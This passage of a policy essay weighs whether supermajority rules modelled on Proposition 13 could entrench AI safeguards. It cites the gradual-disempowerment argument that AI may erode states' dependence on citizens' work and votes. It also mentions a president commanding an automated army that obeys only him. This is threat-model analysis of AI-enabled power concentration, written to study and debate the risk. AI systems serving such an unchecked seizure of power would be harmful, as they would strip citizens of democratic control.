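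Finally, the opponents of an AI safeguard may grow stronger in a way that no earlier interest group did. The owners who benefit from Proposition 13 gained more from it every year, but they still needed other people's votes, and the state still needed everybody's work and taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could weaken that dependence, and the chance of losing a good rule, which is fixed in the formula, would rise every year. There is little sign of this at the ballot box yet, since in November 2026 American towns approved almost every limit on data centres put to a vote, although campaigners say that companies heavily outspent them.

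A safeguard's opponents may grow stronger, which is a reason to entrench it early. But a two-thirds requirement stops only people who still have to win a vote. It would not stop a company that moved its training abroad, or a president whose automated army obeyed only him.
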